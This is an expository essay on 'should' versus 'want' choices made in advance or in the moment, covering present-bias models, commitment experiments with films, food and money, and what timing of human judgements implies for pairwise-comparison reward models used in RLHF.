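# Should and want choices made in advance or in the moment, and what they imply for learning from pairwise comparisons

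## Should options, want options and choices made in advance

People often choose one thing when they plan ahead and another when the moment comes. On Monday, a subscriber to a DVD-by-post service puts a history documentary first on her list and an action film second. Both arrive by Friday, but on Saturday evening she watches the action film and leaves the documentary for another week. Economists have modelled such changes of plan since the 1950s, and psychologists have tested for them with films, food and money. The subject has recently become relevant to AI as well. Developers train systems such as chatbots on human judgements of which of two outputs is better, and these judgements are also choices made at some distance from their effects.

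The subscriber is invented, but her service is Quickflix, an Australian company that Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*. Its customers kept an ordered queue of titles and, on the most popular plan, held three discs at home for as long as they liked. They were choosing for the future when they arranged the queue, and for that night when they took a disc off the shelf.

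### What makes something a should option

In this pair the documentary is the should option and the action film the want option. The words go back to Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who wrote in 1998 about the conflict between what people want to do and what they believe they should do. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, turned the contrast into a definition. Take two options, *s* and *w*. Let *u*₀ stand for the benefit (economists say utility) that a person gets from an option while consuming it, and *F* for the sum of all the benefits that follow, with each one counting slightly less the longer it takes to come. Then *w* is the want option and *s* the should option if and only if

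$$u_0(w) > u_0(s) \quad \text{and} \quad F(w) < F(s).$$

Suppose the documentary gives our subscriber 2 units of benefit while she watches and 7 afterwards, in things she can use at work or in conversation. The action film gives her 5 during and 1 after. Both conditions hold, so the documentary is the should option. Now suppose the alternative to the documentary is an evening of exam revision, worth 0 during and 12 after. Compared with revision, the documentary is the want option. Whether a film is a should option therefore depends on the alternative. When one option is better both during and after, neither label applies and there is no conflict to study.

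Despite its name, a should option is also not always the better choice, and Milkman and colleagues say explicitly that the definition leaves open which option is best. With the numbers above, the documentary is worth 9 in all and the action film 6, so the documentary is the better choice. But if the subscriber comes home exhausted and the action film is worth 9 to her that night, its total rises to 10 and it becomes the better choice. Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues (2015), in *Want-Should Conflict*, add that some people indulge too little because pleasure makes them feel wasteful or irresponsible, though they judge indulging too much to be more common and more harmful.

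Other writers describe roughly the same contrast in different terms. They call should options virtues, necessities, or utilitarian, cognitive or affect-poor goods, and they call want options vices, luxuries, or hedonic, affective or affect-rich goods. These pairs are not quite interchangeable. Khan, Dhar and Wertenbroch (2004) point out in *A Behavioral Decision Theoretic Perspective on Hedonic and Utilitarian Choice* that timing defines should and want, and virtue and vice, but is not essential to hedonic and utilitarian. A flat with a view is hedonic and a flat near the office is utilitarian, but neither harms its owner later. They nevertheless argue that the two contrasts usually coincide. For example, the pleasure of a good wine ends with the last glass, while the benefits of a degree come after the studying is over.

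Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2016), in *Pleasure, Guilt and Regret in Consumption*, think that this last step has misled the field. If every pleasure is a vice, and people regret vices, then nobody could enjoy a pizza without regretting it, yet many people do enjoy pizza without regret. They would reserve the word "vice" for excess. Their objection rests partly on how they word Klaus Wertenbroch's definition of a vice, as something people prefer now rather than later. Khan and Wertenbroch himself define it as what a person prefers when she considers only the immediate consequences and holds the delayed ones fixed. The wording matters because if a switch in preference is part of the definition, no experiment can discover that people switch toward vices. The definition by Milkman and colleagues avoids this circularity, because it sorts options by when their benefits arrive and leaves open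 whether anyone changes her mind.

### Choosing, receiving and living with it

An advance choice is one a person makes now about what she will receive or do later. The subscriber chooses the documentary on Monday, could watch it on Saturday, and gets whatever benefit it brings over the following months. In an immediate choice, a person chooses and receives at the same time, but the consequences can still come much later, as when a chocolate bar eaten on the spot affects her health years afterwards. "Delay" can mean the gap between choosing and receiving or the gap between receiving and the later consequences, so it helps to keep them separate. Advance and immediate choices differ in the first gap, while should and want options differ in what happens during the second.

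Dynamic inconsistency is a systematic change of preference between the same options as the fixed dates of receiving them approach. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines time consistency for sums of money. For example, someone chooses today between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five, then chooses again in four weeks, when the $100 is available immediately. She is time consistent if her ranking is the same on both days, for this and every other such pair.

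Many experiments cited on this subject compare different choices made on the same day, rather than the same choice made in advance and in the moment. In 1983, George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered people a hypothetical choice between $50 at once and $100 in six months, and another between $50 in twelve months and $100 in eighteen. People typically chose the $50 in the first case and the $100 in the second. Bitterly and colleagues list this as an early study of dynamic inconsistency, but by Halevy's definitions it shows a failure of stationarity, the property that a person's ranking on any one day does not change when both payments are delayed by the same amount. Nobody was asked again a year later, so inferring dynamic inconsistency requires also assuming time invariance, meaning that a person judges payments by their distance from the day of asking, whatever the calendar date. Halevy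 proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency imply the third.

Halevy also measured all three. He had first-year students at the University of British Columbia choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, and had them choose again after four or five weeks. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. Among the students who changed their ranking, about half had looked stationary. Someone who had questioned these students only once would therefore have misjudged many of them, some as consistent and others as inconsistent.

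### When a change of mind is evidence

A single reversal shows very little. The subscriber may have had a hard week, or a friend who dislikes documentaries may have come round. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, gives the example of a person who has just had a salad and wants a burger today, but may want the reverse next week. If passing moods like these explained every reversal, people should switch in both directions. Suppose 100 people order a snack for next week, half of them fruit and half chocolate. If ten from each group change their minds on the day, the share choosing fruit is still 50 percent. But if thirty people switch from fruit to chocolate and nobody switches back, the share falls to 20 percent, which whims that were equally likely in either direction could not produce. The slides report a one-sided shift of this kind among thirsty subjects.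 When the choice was between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes, 60 percent took the smaller drink, compared with 30 percent when both drinks were delayed by a further twenty minutes.

A shift in one direction across many people is therefore evidence of dynamic inconsistency, but weaker evidence than researchers long supposed. In the best-known result on food choice, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead and about a fifth did so on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show how dynamically consistent people could produce this result.

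- On the day, each person has a 20 percent chance of feeling overfed. In that state the unhealthy snack is worth 5 units less to her than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 unit more.
- Someone who cannot tell in advance how she will feel expects the unhealthy snack to be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one, so she orders the healthy one.
- Let 38 percent of people be in that position, and let the other 62 percent know already how they will feel. The share ordering the healthy snack in advance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent.
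- On the day everyone knows, and only the overfed 20 percent want it.

About 30 percent of the whole group switches to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper gives the figure as 38 percent, but that counts everyone who was uncertain, and a fifth of them stay with the healthy snack.) No one in the example gives extra weight to the present, and those who switch do so because they learn something. In the published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove that for a choice between two options, and for a wide class of richer choices, data of this form rule out time consistency only if the later ranking is *always* the reverse of the earlier one, which almost never happens in real data.

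The example works because the rare state has stakes five times as large as the common one, and because those stakes happen to favour the healthy snack. Explaining the whole literature this way would require a similar imbalance for films, exercise and saving, each time favouring the should option. That is possible, but it seems a large coincidence, and present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, is a simpler explanation. However, Strack and Taubinsky also find that stable differences between people in their time preferences explain only a small part of who revises a choice, which suggests that passing tastes and new information matter a good deal. A one-sided shift makes dynamic inconsistency likely, but we can't infer from it how large the inconsistency is.

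### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts to get higher numbers. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the number, and for most things people care about, nobody knows how to write it down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps around the house. People who could never write such a rule can still judge which of two attempts is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability.

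Developers train a chatbot roughly as outlined in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first train the model to imitate examples of good replies, then collect pairwise comparisons. For example, a student asks for help with an algebra exercise. One reply explains the method and leaves the last step to the student, while the other just gives the answer. A rater reads both and marks the better one. The developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a score. Finally, they train the chatbot to write replies that score well. In this last stage, the reward model replaces the raters and scores replies that no rater has seen.

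Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes it, is the Bradley–Terry model. If replies *A* and *B* have scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), the probability that a rater picks *A* is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

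The logarithm of the odds of choosing *A* equals the difference between the two scores. If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, a rater picks *A* with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73 percent. Developers observe the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If three raters in four prefer *A*, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, about 1.10. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that such methods keep the same assumptions about preference.

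The formula contains only two scores. It has no term for when the rater chose, how long anyone will wait before using the reply, who the rater was, or whether she was choosing for herself or for a student she will never meet. Researchers have begun to worry about several of these omissions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* warns that a single set of scores can be badly wrong when raters disagree with one another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds that one person's criteria can shift as she gains experience, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) identifies the assumption of stable preferences as a weakness that RLHF shares with direct preference optimisation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in widely used datasets the typical annotator often gives scores that differ by 15 points or more to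 very similar requests and replies. These scores are inconsistent, but they do not show dynamic inconsistency, which would require the time of receiving the reply to vary.

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the thirsty subjects' choices for right now put the small drink 0.41 above the large one, while scores fitted to their choices for twenty minutes later put it 0.85 below. Each pair of scores describes its own data exactly, but the formula does not record which delay the choices were for. With chatbots, it is unclear whether raters choose by what they want now or by what they would want later. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, the standard method assumes that they judge in line with their long-term objectives. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that quick comparisons, cut off from any later use of the reply, favour whatever wins immediate approval.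 The algebra rater should tend to choose the reply that teaches the method on the first view, and the one that gives the answer on the second.

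## Why delay changes the choice

When the Quickflix subscriber chooses a film for next week instead of tonight, both films are a week further away. If the wait reduced each film's value by the same proportion, she would still choose the same one. Delay can change her choice only if it reduces the action film's value by a larger proportion than the documentary's. The usual explanation is that she discounts everything that isn't immediate. Most of what the action film offers is immediate when she chooses for tonight, but none of it is when she chooses for next week.

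### Extra weight on the present

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, explain the switch with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson later popularised. Let *u*ₜ be the benefit a person will get *t* periods from now. Her value today for the whole stream of benefits is

$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots + \delta^T u_T).$$

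She applies the factor δ (delta), which is at most 1, once for every period of waiting, as in ordinary discounting. She applies the factor β, also at most 1, once to everything that is not immediate, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics. If β is 0.5, then before ordinary discounting, a benefit now counts twice as much as the same benefit at any later time.

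In Read and van Leeuwen's example, the should option gives 25 units of benefit when the person receives it and 200 in the following period, while the want option gives 100 in each. They set β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that only present bias is at work. For an immediate choice the values are

$$\text{should: } 25 + 0.5 \times 200 = 125, \qquad \text{want: } 100 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150,$$

and she takes the want option. If she chooses one period ahead, nothing is immediate and β halves everything:

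$$\text{should: } 0.5 \times (25 + 200) = 112.5, \qquad \text{want: } 0.5 \times (100 + 100) = 100.$$

Now she takes the should option. The delay reduced the value of the want option by 50 units and that of the should option by only 12.5, because 100 units of the want option's benefit had been immediate, but only 25 of the should option's.

To see when this happens in general, let *S* be the want option's short-term advantage (here 100 − 25 = 75) and *D* the should option's long-term advantage (200 − 100 = 100). Keep δ at 1. In an immediate choice *S* counts in full and *D* is scaled down, so she takes the want option if *S* > β*D*. In an advance choice β multiplies both and cancels out, so she takes the should option if *S* < *D*. Her choice therefore reverses exactly when

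$$\beta D < S < D.$$

In the example, the inequality is 50 < 75 < 100. If β were 0.8, the lower limit would be 80, so she would keep to her plan. If δ is below 1 and the long-term benefits arrive *k* periods after the short-term ones, δᵏ*D* replaces *D*.

Two predictions follow. First, reversals go in only one direction. A present-biased person may plan to watch the documentary and end up watching the action film, but she never does the opposite, because *S* > *D* implies *S* > β*D*. Second, once neither option is immediate, further delay makes no difference, so she ranks the two films the same way for next week as for next month.

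Exponential discounting can't produce a reversal. With β = 1 the condition becomes *D* < *S* < *D*, which no number satisfies. Postponing two streams of benefits by *n* periods multiplies both of their exponentially discounted values by δⁿ, so their ranking stays the same. For example, a very impatient person with δ = 0.6 might value the should option at 145 and the want option at 160 when choosing for now, and at 87 and 96 when choosing one period ahead. She takes the want option both times. Impatience alone can explain why people choose want options, but not why they change their minds. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that people who don't discount at a constant rate systematically depart from their plans.

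### Foreseeing the switch

A naive person does not expect her present bias to return, so when she orders the documentary, she believes she will watch it. A sophisticated person knows that on Saturday she will want the action film. Both have the same β and make the same two choices if nothing stops them, but only the sophisticated person sees a reason to commit herself in advance. In the numerical example, the should option is worth 12.5 units more than the want option when viewed from one period ahead. The sophisticated person would give up as much as 12.5 units to make sure she gets it, for instance by keeping the alternative out of the house. The naive person would give up nothing, since she thinks she will choose the should option anyway.

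Some people are in between: they know that they are present-biased but underestimate by how much. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who have written much of the theory on this, describe such a person by the β she expects to have later. Suppose her true β is 0.5 and she expects 0.8. She expects to value *D* at 80, more than the 75 she would gain from the want option, so she doesn't expect to switch. But when the time comes she will value *D* at only 50, and she will switch.

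Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, report evidence that people are too optimistic about their future choices. They told 66 women that they would choose one free magazine that week and another the next. The options included two serious magazines, *The Economist* and *Fortune*, and two lighter ones. Half of the women, picked at random, said in advance which magazine they would like the following week, and 67 percent of them named a serious one. The others made no prediction, and only 36 percent of them took a serious one the following week. However, because the question asked what they would like, some women may have named a magazine they wished to choose rather than one they expected to choose.

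A better test would offer people a commitment and see who takes it. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, did this in a college canteen in Bavaria. In three weekly sessions, 73 students chose lunches for the same day and for the same weekday a week later. In the second session, the researchers let them give up their next same-day choice to guarantee that they would get a lunch they had ordered in advance. Just over half accepted. Before the offer, both those who later accepted and those who refused had switched to less healthy main dishes when choosing for the same day, but those who accepted had also switched to healthier desserts. Danzer and Zeidler conclude that the students who accepted were already controlling themselves, and that those who refused were at least partly naive.

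The difference between the groups is too uncertain to support much of this. In Danzer and Zeidler's estimates, the weight that students gave to fruit and vegetables in desserts rose by 0.92 among those who accepted a commitment and by 0.28 among those who refused. The gap is 0.64, and its standard error works out at about 0.56. Refusing is also ambiguous, because a sophisticated person may refuse if she thinks she might learn something before next week.

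### Other reasons for the switch

β says how much weight a person gives the present but not why. Several other accounts try to explain the conflict itself, and they disagree with the β–δ model about who wants commitment, which goods cause trouble and what, apart from time, can set off a switch.

One family of models divides the person in two. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the moment. The planner's main tool is to limit what the doer can choose from. One example, mentioned by Kivetz and Simonson (2002) in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, is the Christmas club, a savings account that keeps people from their money until December. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine turned a similar idea into a formal game in 2006. Their long-run self can overrule the short-run self, but this takes effort, and the effort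 rises with the pleasure forgone. If each further bit of restraint takes more effort than the last, a person who is already using her self-control on something else should give in more often. The β–δ model has no such effect, since β is a constant.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model has no second self. A person has one set of preferences, but finds tempting options unpleasant to turn down. Suppose that, looking ahead, the subscriber values the documentary at 9 and the action film at 6, and that the action film has a pull of 2 when it is within reach. If she has both discs at home, she watches the documentary, because 9 is more than 6 + 2, but resisting the action film takes away 2, leaving her with 7. If she has only the documentary, she gets the full 9. She would therefore pay to keep the action film out of the house, even though she would not have watched it. A sophisticated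 person in the β–δ model would pay nothing here, because she pays only to prevent a choice she would otherwise make. If the pull were 4, the subscriber would give in, because 6 + 4 is more than 9, and she would have known that when she ordered.

Loewenstein attributes the change to bodily and emotional states such as hunger, thirst, pain, craving and fear, which he calls visceral factors. When such a state is strong, it crowds out other goals, and when it lies in the future, people give it too little weight. He cites a study of expectant mothers, most of whom said before the birth that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. Most of them reversed the decision, but only after labour had begun, and this included women who had given birth before. Loewenstein counts this as evidence against hyperbolic discounting, in which the extra weight on the near future grows smoothly as an event approaches, so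 some women should have changed their minds in the last days of pregnancy. The objection doesn't apply to the β–δ model if "now" is short, because in that model the preference doesn't reverse until the pain is immediate.

Other evidence in Loewenstein's paper is harder to explain with the β–δ model. Biscuit shops blow the smell of baking into shopping centres, although the smell doesn't make the biscuits available any sooner. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a better one. They found waiting harder when they could see either treat, even the better one, but a photograph of the treats made waiting easier. The delays were the same throughout, so a discount factor alone can't account for the differences. Loewenstein's account also implies that impatience is specific to whatever satisfies the current state. Hunger should make a person more short-sighted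 about food but not about money, whereas a single β would apply to both.

According to Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's construal level theory, people picture distant events abstractly, in terms of their goals, and near events concretely, in terms of effort and convenience. Someone might see the documentary as a chance to learn some history when it is a week away, and as two hours of subtitles after a long day on the evening itself. The theory also covers kinds of distance other than time, so choosing for a stranger or for an unlikely event should have the same effect as choosing for next month. Under the theory, distance favours options that serve a person's general goals. These aren't always should options, because one of those goals may be to have more fun.

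The theory has recently failed an important test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026) tested 11,775 people in laboratories across 27 countries and regions to see whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. With an effect of 0.92, a random person thinking about the distant future would think more abstractly than a random person thinking about the near future 74 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for an effect of 0.08. The effects of distance in space (0.04) and of improbability (0.03) were indistinguishable from zero, and social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly until the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. Defenders of the theory reply that many participants were not paying attention. Inattention would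 shrink an effect, but it would have to be extreme to reduce 0.92 to 0.08. These results don't cast doubt on the finding that people choose differently for later, but they make abstract thinking an unlikely explanation for it.

### Committing to luxuries

People don't always choose should options in advance. Kivetz and Simonson found that some use a commitment to force themselves to indulge. In one of their studies, travellers waiting at an airport chose which prize they would want if they won a lottery. Of those offered a $70 massage or facial instead of $80 in cash, 25 percent took the massage. Of those offered $70 of grocery credit instead of $80 in cash, only 9 percent took the credit. Yet when a third group chose between the massage and the groceries, 63 percent took the groceries. Kivetz and Simonson's explanation is that some people expect to spend any cash on necessities, so they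 take the massage to stop themselves.

Delay strengthened this tendency. In another experiment, women chose between an $80 spa treatment and $85 in cash as their prize if they won a real lottery. When the draw was a week away, 18 percent chose the spa (10 of 56), compared with 36 percent (24 of 66) when it was fourteen weeks away. In four versions with imaginary prizes, the share choosing the luxury also rose with delay, by 5 to 11 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Kivetz and Simonson report that delay mattered significantly more when the prize was real. Their counts give weaker support for that, since the shifts for real and imaginary prizes in this experiment differ by 13 points, with a standard error of about 11.

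If the spa is the want option, the β–δ model makes the wrong prediction whether a week counts as "later" or "now". If it counts as "later", neither prize is immediate in either condition, and moving the draw from one week to fourteen should change nothing. If it counts as "now", the longer delay should make the spa *less* popular. The model can fit the result if the spa is instead the should option, perhaps because parting with the cash hurts at the time while the benefit of a rest lasts. Some of the women's explanations support this reading. Among the 40 who chose the spa over imaginary cash, 83 percent said that it would make sure they enjoyed themselves, or that the cash would have gone on bills and the like. But the pain of spending then has to be measured separately, because inferring it from the choices would make the label circular.

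Planner-and-doer models can accommodate the result if the doer is assumed to prefer saving, and Gul and Pesendorfer's model can if thrift is treated as the temptation. The visceral account explains it less easily, because people don't crave groceries, though Loewenstein does include emotions, and guilt about spending could count as one. Kivetz and Simonson relied on construal level theory, which led them to also predict that an unlikely prize would affect choices as a distant one does. They asked people to imagine winning either a European holiday worth $2,900 or $3,000 in cash. Thirteen percent chose the holiday when the odds of winning were one in 50, and 36 percent did when the odds were one in a million. Two other research teams had found similar effects of long odds. The replication gives little reason to think that improbability makes people think more abstractly, so the effect probably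 needs another explanation. It may simply be that at one in a million people give up almost nothing by choosing the prize that is nicer to daydream about.

### Knowing that there will be a second choice

Khan and Dhar's main experiments concern immediate choices and vary only what people expect to happen afterwards. In the first, 80 students chose a film to rent for free that weekend. Of those who knew of only one choice, 57.5 percent took a lowbrow film, compared with 80 percent of those who had learned that they would choose again the following week. The pattern was the same for magazines (53 against 83 percent) and for a large cookie over a plain fat-free yogurt (57 against 83 percent). With money, 37 percent took 100 rupees at once over 175 rupees in two weeks, and 65 percent did so when they expected the same offer a month later.

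A wish for variety would be an obvious explanation, with the cookie this week and the yogurt next. But when Khan and Dhar let people make the second choice of magazine, those who had indulged more in the first week did not compensate. Over both weeks they took light magazines 68 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people who had known of only one choice. The most informative experiment fixed what would come next:

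| What 160 women expected next week | Share choosing the cookie now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yogurt | 90% |
| A cookie | 42.5% |

Khan and Dhar infer that people excuse today's cookie with next week's yogurt, and that those free to choose next week act as if they will probably choose the yogurt. In the earlier snack experiment, the guilt women expected to feel about the cookie fell from 4.6 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale when they knew they would choose again. An unrelated future choice, between films, had no clear effect on guilt or choice. The groups were small, often 30 or 40 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction was the same in every experiment.

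Naivety alone does not explain this. In the β–δ formula, whatever a person expects to eat next week adds the same amount to the value of today's cookie and today's yogurt, so it can't affect which of them is worth more. The same is true of the dual-self and temptation models in their basic forms. Each needs an extra term for guilt, which lowers the want option's short-term advantage from *S* to *S* − *g*, and the guilt *g* must depend on what the person believes about the future. With that term added, people who are optimistic about next week's choice feel less guilt about taking the cookie today, so they are more likely to take it. The visceral account doesn't explain the result either, because hearing about next week doesn't make anyone hungrier. Several economists had argued that a broad view promotes self-control, because people who see one cigarette as part of a year's smoking will find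 it harder to excuse. Khan and Dhar's results only partly support this. When they told people that today's choice was the best guide to next week's, the share taking the cookie fell from 90 to 53 percent, about the same as among people who knew of only one choice.

### Choosing and naming a price

Preferences between pleasant and useful things can also shift without any delay. In *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, O'Donnell (2019) asked some people to choose between two products and others to state the most they would pay for each. Between rubbish bags and ice cream, 28 percent of those choosing took the bags, but 86 percent of those naming prices put a higher price on the bags. For toilet paper and ice cream, the figures were 36 and 90 percent. The gap appeared in all ten comparisons, including those between close substitutes. For example, 52 percent chose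 a granola bar over a chocolate bar, while 81 percent of those naming prices put a higher price on the granola bar. O'Donnell calls the products utilitarian and hedonic, terms that are close to should and want for the snack bars but fit toilet paper less well.

People who are asked for a price may simply recall what things cost in shops, and the utilitarian product was the more expensive one in all five comparisons that displayed retail prices. O'Donnell addresses this with two experiments in which people bid real money. In the first, each person received a dollar and stated the most they would pay for a small bottle of hand sanitiser and for a chocolate. The researchers then picked one of the two products and drew a price at random, and the person bought the product if the price was no higher than their bid, so people did best by bidding their true value. Among bidders, 71 percent favoured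 the sanitiser, compared with 56 percent of people who chose between the products. In the second experiment, 52 percent of bidders and 41 percent of choosers favoured toothpaste over a chocolate bar. The effect persists with real money, but it is much smaller than the gaps of more than 50 points in the most striking imaginary cases. The products differ too, so we can't tell how much of the reduction is due to the money.

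O'Donnell argues that people choose by feeling but stop and think when they set a price. When participants had to write down one benefit of each product before choosing, the share choosing rubbish bags over ice cream rose from 21 to 44 percent. The exercise did not change the prices people named. The form of the answer does not seem to matter. People who picked which product they would pay more for behaved like those who named prices, and people who rated how likely they were to choose each product behaved like those who chose.

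A β–δ agent has one ranking at any moment, and it should not depend on how someone asks for it, so the model can't explain this result without an added theory of how the question affects the answer. Dual-self models explain it better if naming a price engages the patient self, and so does the visceral account if seeing ice cream produces a small craving that arithmetic interrupts. But choosing side by side doesn't always favour pleasure. Kivetz and Simonson offered 183 travellers either $2 or a ticket in a real lottery. When the ticket came with a choice of prizes, 22 percent entered for a $200 restaurant dinner and 53 percent for $200 in cash. When each person heard about only one prize, 84 percent of those offered the dinner entered, as did 65 percent of those offered the cash. Here the direct comparison favoured the practical option, probably because it made plain that cash can buy a dinner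 and much else.

### Whether measured present bias predicts what people eat

If present bias causes people to abandon healthy plans, people who show more of it in other decisions should eat worse. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) tested this in *Time Preferences and Food Choice* with 807 Americans on low incomes who photographed their grocery receipts and kept food diaries. Each shopper answered two questions about how long they would wait for a payment that grew from $50 to as much as $63. The earliest payment was a week away in one question and immediate in the other. Shoppers who chose a shorter wait when they could be paid immediately counted as present-focused, and their score was the difference between the two waits.

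Shoppers whose score was one standard deviation higher spent 50 cents less on fruit and vegetables per trip, about a tenth of the average, and ate 0.23 fewer servings a day, from an average of about 2.5. Among shoppers who could choose between a discount on fruit and vegetables and one on baked goods, those with a score one standard deviation higher were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to pick the healthy discount. Shoppers with high scores responded more strongly to the discounts, enough to make up for their lower spending.

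Brownback and colleagues call the measure highly predictive, which seems too strong. The effects are unlikely to be chance, but they are small. The 50 cents is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in individual spending on fruit and vegetables, which was about $9, and the difference in servings is about a tenth of the standard deviation in servings. Three-quarters of the shoppers gave the same answer to both questions. Only about 9 percent were present-focused, and 16 percent did the opposite, waiting longer when they could have had money at once. The correlation may therefore reflect unusually patient answers as much as present bias. The score also doesn't measure β. In the β–δ model, making the first payment immediate can only lead someone to take that payment or leave her choice unchanged, but the score also counts other moves, such as from the tenth option to the eighth.

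Danzer and Zeidler made a more direct comparison, estimating each student's present bias separately for food and for money. In the money task, students divided €10 between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. The average β for money was 1.015, with a standard error of 0.017, which shows no sign of present bias. In the food task, the share of fruit and vegetables in main dishes fell from 39 percent in advance choices to 34 percent in immediate ones, while in desserts it rose from 26 to 37 percent. Over the whole meal there was no detectable change. Whether a researcher found dynamic inconsistency, and in which direction, would therefore have depended on which part of the meal they measured.

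Students who were more present-biased about money were not reliably more present-biased about food. The correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.19, depending on how the researchers measured healthiness, and was never statistically significant. The two could still be related. With 72 students, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.40, and estimates based on a few lunches per person are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Two studies that Danzer and Zeidler cite did find a significant correlation between money and snack choices. We might also expect choices about money to differ from choices about food, because people who receive €10 today can wait to spend and enjoy it.

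Loewenstein's account predicts only a weak link between a person's choices about money and about food, because hunger makes a student waiting for lunch want food more but not money. If each person had a single β for both, the link would be strong. The evidence so far favours a link of intermediate strength, which was detectable among 807 shoppers but is too weak for a person's choices about money to predict much about what she will choose for lunch.

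## Films chosen for tonight and for later

It is easier to tell when people benefit from a film than from money, because they enjoy a film when they watch it but can put money aside for later. Researchers have compared films chosen for tonight with films chosen for later, in an experiment with rental videos and in the records of Quickflix, a DVD-by-post company. The shift towards want options appears in both, but it is far larger in the experiment.

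### Twenty-four videos

In *Mixing Virtue and Vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had some people choose several films at once, for viewing on different days, and had others choose one film at a time. The first group was mostly choosing for later, while the second was always choosing for the immediate future. The researchers called highbrow films virtues and lowbrow films vices. As they predicted, people who chose several films at once picked more virtues than people who chose one at a time.

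The list had 24 titles. The lowbrow ones included *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, *Groundhog Day* and *My Cousin Vinny*, and the highbrow ones included *Schindler's List* and the subtitled *Like Water for Chocolate*. Bushong (2022), in *Applications of Present Bias*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the share choosing a lowbrow film by day of viewing:

| Film chosen for | Lowbrow | Highbrow |
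|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 66% | 34% |
| 7 days later | 37% | 63% |
| 14 days later | 29% | 71% |

The lowbrow share falls by 37 points, 29 of them in the first week. The β–δ model predicts roughly this pattern, because in that model delay stops mattering once neither film is immediate. The other 8 points might be chance (Bushong doesn't give the number of participants), or the extra weight on the near future might fade gradually. Read and colleagues based their prediction on hyperbolic discounting, in which that weight fades gradually.

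The labels are open to argument. The blogger spamsink, in *A propos de embarras de richesse*, reproduces a newspaper report in which Loewenstein describes *Schindler's List* as "really miserable to watch but you feel like you should watch it". The blogger objects that at least one of *My Cousin Vinny* and *Groundhog Day* isn't lowbrow, and that *Schindler's List* is so long that it came on two discs. The objection about length matters more, because putting off a very long film until a free evening is sensible planning and has nothing to do with how worthy the film is.

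*More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004) includes an email from a reader with a different complaint. Read and colleagues define a vice as something that brings a small reward now and a large harm later, and the reader can't see what harm a comedy does later, apart from the wasted time. That is a good reason to avoid the word "vice", but it doesn't undermine the experiment. A harmless film can still be a want option if it offers more on the night and less afterwards than the alternative.

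### Choosing several things at once

The comparison between the two groups has a more serious difficulty, which Read and colleagues set out to study. People who choose several things together tend to choose a mixture. Someone who would pick a comedy on any single evening may pick two comedies and a drama when choosing three films at once. Her list then includes a highbrow film even though the delay has not changed her taste.

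This tendency is strong even when none of the options is worthy. In 1990 Simonson had students choose snacks for three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose one on each day. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the experiment in 16 university classes that met once a week, with a choice of chocolate bars, biscuits, crackers, nuts and crisps. The corresponding figures were 45 percent and 8 percent.

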